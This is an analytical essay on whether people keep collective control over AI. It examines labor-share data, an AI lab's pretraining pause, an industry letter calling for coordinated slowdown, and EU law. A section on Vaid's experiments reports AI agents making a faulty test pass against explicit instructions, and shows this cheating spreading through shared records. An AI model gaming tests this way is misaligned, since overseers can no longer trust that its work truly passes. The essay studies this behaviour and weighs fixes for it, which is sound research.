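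### Who receives the income

Kulveit and colleagues use two figures to show that the economy still depends on people as workers and consumers. Labor receives about 60 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP), a share they describe as remarkably stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. They expect the labor share to fall toward zero if AI replaces most work, but think people might still gain from growth through capital ownership, redistribution or a universal basic income.

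Employee compensation has since fallen to a low of 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, while corporate profits took a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The year is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), which used Commerce Department figures.

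The 49.6 and 60 percent figures measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that workers have lost ten points. The 60 percent figure includes what self-employed people earn by their own work, which employee compensation leaves out. The official labor share stood at 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, its lowest level, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a speech in which Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said that the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001.

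Barr's account weakens both the claim that the share has been stable and the case for blaming AI for its decline. The decline began more than 20 years before companies could buy AI systems able to do much office work. AI may have contributed in the past few years, but we can't tell from the share alone by how much.

Even if AI had caused the entire fall in labor's share of income, this would not yet be a loss by humanity, because capital income also goes to humans. CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy* describes the change as more of the economy's gains flowing to corporations and investors. Suppose 100 people share an income of 100 units, all earn the same wage, and ten of them own all the capital in equal parts. Labor's share then falls from 60 percent to 50.

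| | Labor receives 60, capital 40 | Labor receives 50, capital 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 90 people without capital | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Each of the ten owners | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| All 100 people together | 100 | 100 |

The 90 people without capital lose a sixth of their income to the ten owners, but the human total stays the same, so the pooled-share reading is as true after the change as before. If the economy also grew by a fifth, the 90 would have as much income as they started with, but a smaller share of the total. They would be disempowered relative to the owners, even though no income would have shifted away from humans.

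National accounts would not necessarily show a real loss by humanity either. They divide income among workers, owners and governments, and have no line for income that an AI controls. If a company's AI managers stopped paying dividends and ignored every instruction from shareholders, its earnings would still appear as corporate profits. To detect the loss, a statistician would have to find out whether any human could get at the money.

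Consumer spending is similarly limited as evidence. It could remain at 70 percent of GDP while a small group of owners did more and more of the spending. The falling labor share fits the beginning of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which workers lose bargaining power, but it gives no information about the end, in which owners lose power too.

### Pauses, appeals and laws

Evidence for the collective reading has to come from what people do together, such as the attempts to slow AI down that made up a good deal of AI news in 2026. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. No incident had prompted the delay, which was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the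 trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The six-week delay would have little effect on the wider race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. In the group's model, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay's length. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic continued its other research, and its rivals did not pause any of their work.

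A rule that everyone had to follow would do more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Lifland estimates that this would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock 2026) applies the same group's model to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It forecasts a delay of 126 days from a 60-day wait and 37 days from a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment. Research slows only a little because it continues with the best model already in use. These forecasts share a model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

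Anthropic's delay supports the some-humans reading, since the people who run one company could hold it back at some disadvantage to themselves. The delay is little evidence for or against the collective reading, because a single abstainer in the community of 100 changes almost nothing, whether or not all 100 could make a binding agreement. The two or three days also do not measure whether the delay improved security and alignment, which was its stated purpose.

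*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, addresses the collective problem directly. Its signatories, who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They say that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow down together. In a personal comment, the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic show that his claim is too strong for a stop of a few weeks, though it may be true of a long one.

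The letter is good evidence that well-informed people want a means of control they do not yet have. Signing it does not give them that means, but it may help. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. But the signatories are volunteers from a single industry, so their wishes cannot be taken to represent those of people generally.

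The companies' leaders have been quick to agree when only words were involved. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh 2026) recounts that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly agreed the same day. The US and Chinese governments did not take up the call. By early December, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law. These attempts at collective control could still succeed or fail. A few months without a law prove little, since the Montreal Protocol came more than a decade after scientists discovered the danger of CFCs.

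On 2 December 2026 the European Union's ban on AI "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people, began to apply. Elected governments and a parliament agreed on the rule, and it now binds companies that never consented to it. The ban is better evidence for the collective reading than any letter or bill, because it turned a shared wish into an enforceable limit. It does not yet show that the apps have disappeared.

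The ban was also an easy case. Hardly anyone defends these apps in public, and a country that bans them gives up no important industry and no military advantage. A limit on automating jobs or on training more capable models would be costly, and countries outside the agreement could gain from it. The amendment that introduced the ban also postponed EU duties on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Someone who counts the ban as collective steering should also count the postponement, since the same institutions decided both, and then ask whether Europeans wanted the postponement.

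Parekh also reports that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June 2026 and then restricted access to OpenAI's. If so, officials still had enough control over a leading company to stop its products within weeks. Whether the people had control depends on whether the officials would have acted differently if the public had wanted something else.

### From single agents to groups of agents

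A group of AI agents can behave much worse than its members do alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) demonstrates this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the test and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

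Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. Among agents that could open a shared record, 94 percent cheated when they could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4 percent when they saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still copied the approach. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

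The effect was not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. A warning from an honest agent also helped a good deal if it came before the cheat was accepted. With the warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, and 82 percent cheated when the record marked it as accepted.

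These results refute the inference that agents which behave well in separate tests will behave well together. They do not show that people with AIs will lose control together, because only AIs took part. The mechanism is also different. In the community of 100, every AI obeys its owner and the trouble comes from the owners' incentives, whereas Vaid's agents broke explicit instructions, apparently because they found in the record a working method and a kind of permission.

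If anything, the experiments bear on the distributive reading. Developers usually test an assistant by itself, but its owner may send it to work alongside other people's agents, where it could pick up habits that did not appear in the tests. Testing it in isolation may overstate how well each person directs an AI. Whether people could correct the group is a separate question. Adding one line to the record, stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, cut copying from 96 percent to 68 percent. People could use this method, but the experiments do not show whether companies would.

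| Evidence | What it supports best | Common overreach |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: lower scores after people lose an AI assistant | A short-term loss of skill in individuals | Humanity is losing the ability to govern itself. |
| Sharma and colleagues: severe distortion potential in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations | The distributive reading, for users of one assistant | People who are in charge of their chats are in charge of society. |
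| OpenAI's 19 published cases | A limit on the distributive reading, since some agents disobey | AI is out of control, or 19 is so few that control is safe. |
| The falling US labor share | A shift of income from workers to owners | Humans are losing the economy to AI. |
| Consumer spending at about 70 percent of US GDP | The pooled-share reading | Ordinary people steer the economy. |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | The some-humans reading | Humanity can slow AI whenever it wants, or never can. |
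| *Pacing the Frontier* and the US bills | A wish for collective control | Control is on its way, or has already failed. |
| The EU ban on nudification apps | The collective reading, for one outcome in one region | Democracies can impose costly limits on AI too. |
| Vaid: cheating spreads among agents | Groups of AIs can behave worse than single AIs | People with obedient AIs will fail to coordinate. |

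### Measurements that would test the collective reading

None of this evidence measures directly whether outcomes depend on what people together want. Chin and colleagues warn that a control loop can fail because its information arrives too late or lacks detail, and income shares have both faults. They register a change after it has happened and do not show who can reverse it. Better measurements would follow wishes through to results:

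- **How often public wishes take effect.** Researchers could list proposed AI policies and poll people on them before governments decide. Suppose most people favor 100 of the proposals and oppose another 100. If governments adopt 40 of the popular ones and 10 of the unpopular ones, public support raises the chance of adoption by 30 percentage points. A difference of zero would mean that adoption does not depend on what most people want. Kulveit and colleagues' argument predicts that the difference will shrink as states and companies rely less on human work. Repeating the calculation for rich and poor citizens separately would show whether outcomes follow everyone's wishes or only those of a few. Researchers should also check whether an adopted policy worked, since a law without effect is not control.
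- **How long correction takes.** For each serious incident, a regulator could record when it began, when someone noticed, when someone decided what to do and when the harm stopped. The months before OpenAI discovered or disclosed two critical cases belong in such a record. If AI systems cause harm faster each year while people take as long as before to respond, control is weakening, even if the number of incidents stays the same.
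- **Whether people can do without a system.** A hospital or ministry could switch off an AI system for a planned week and measure which services continue, much as a building holds a fire drill. Testing several institutions that use the same model would show whether they would all fail at once. These drills test reversibility.
- **What an agreement would add.** Forecasters could run the same model with one company waiting 60 days, then all American companies, then American and Chinese companies together. The differences would show how much depends on cooperation, and how much a single holdout could spoil. The result would only be as good as the model, but it would separate the weakness of one company's pause from the weakness of pausing in general.
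- **Whether AI advisers help people agree.** Experimenters could put groups of people in a situation like that of the community of 100, with real money at stake, and ask them beforehand which outcome they would like best. Some groups would have AI advisers, some would have AIs that could make binding agreements for them, and some would have no AI. If groups with advisers reached their preferred outcome more often, even with a few members who refused to join, the optimists' missing premise would gain support. If advisers only helped members get ahead of one another, the premise would lose it. Small groups in a laboratory differ from competing states, so a good result would be more convincing if it held as the groups grew larger and the stakes rose.
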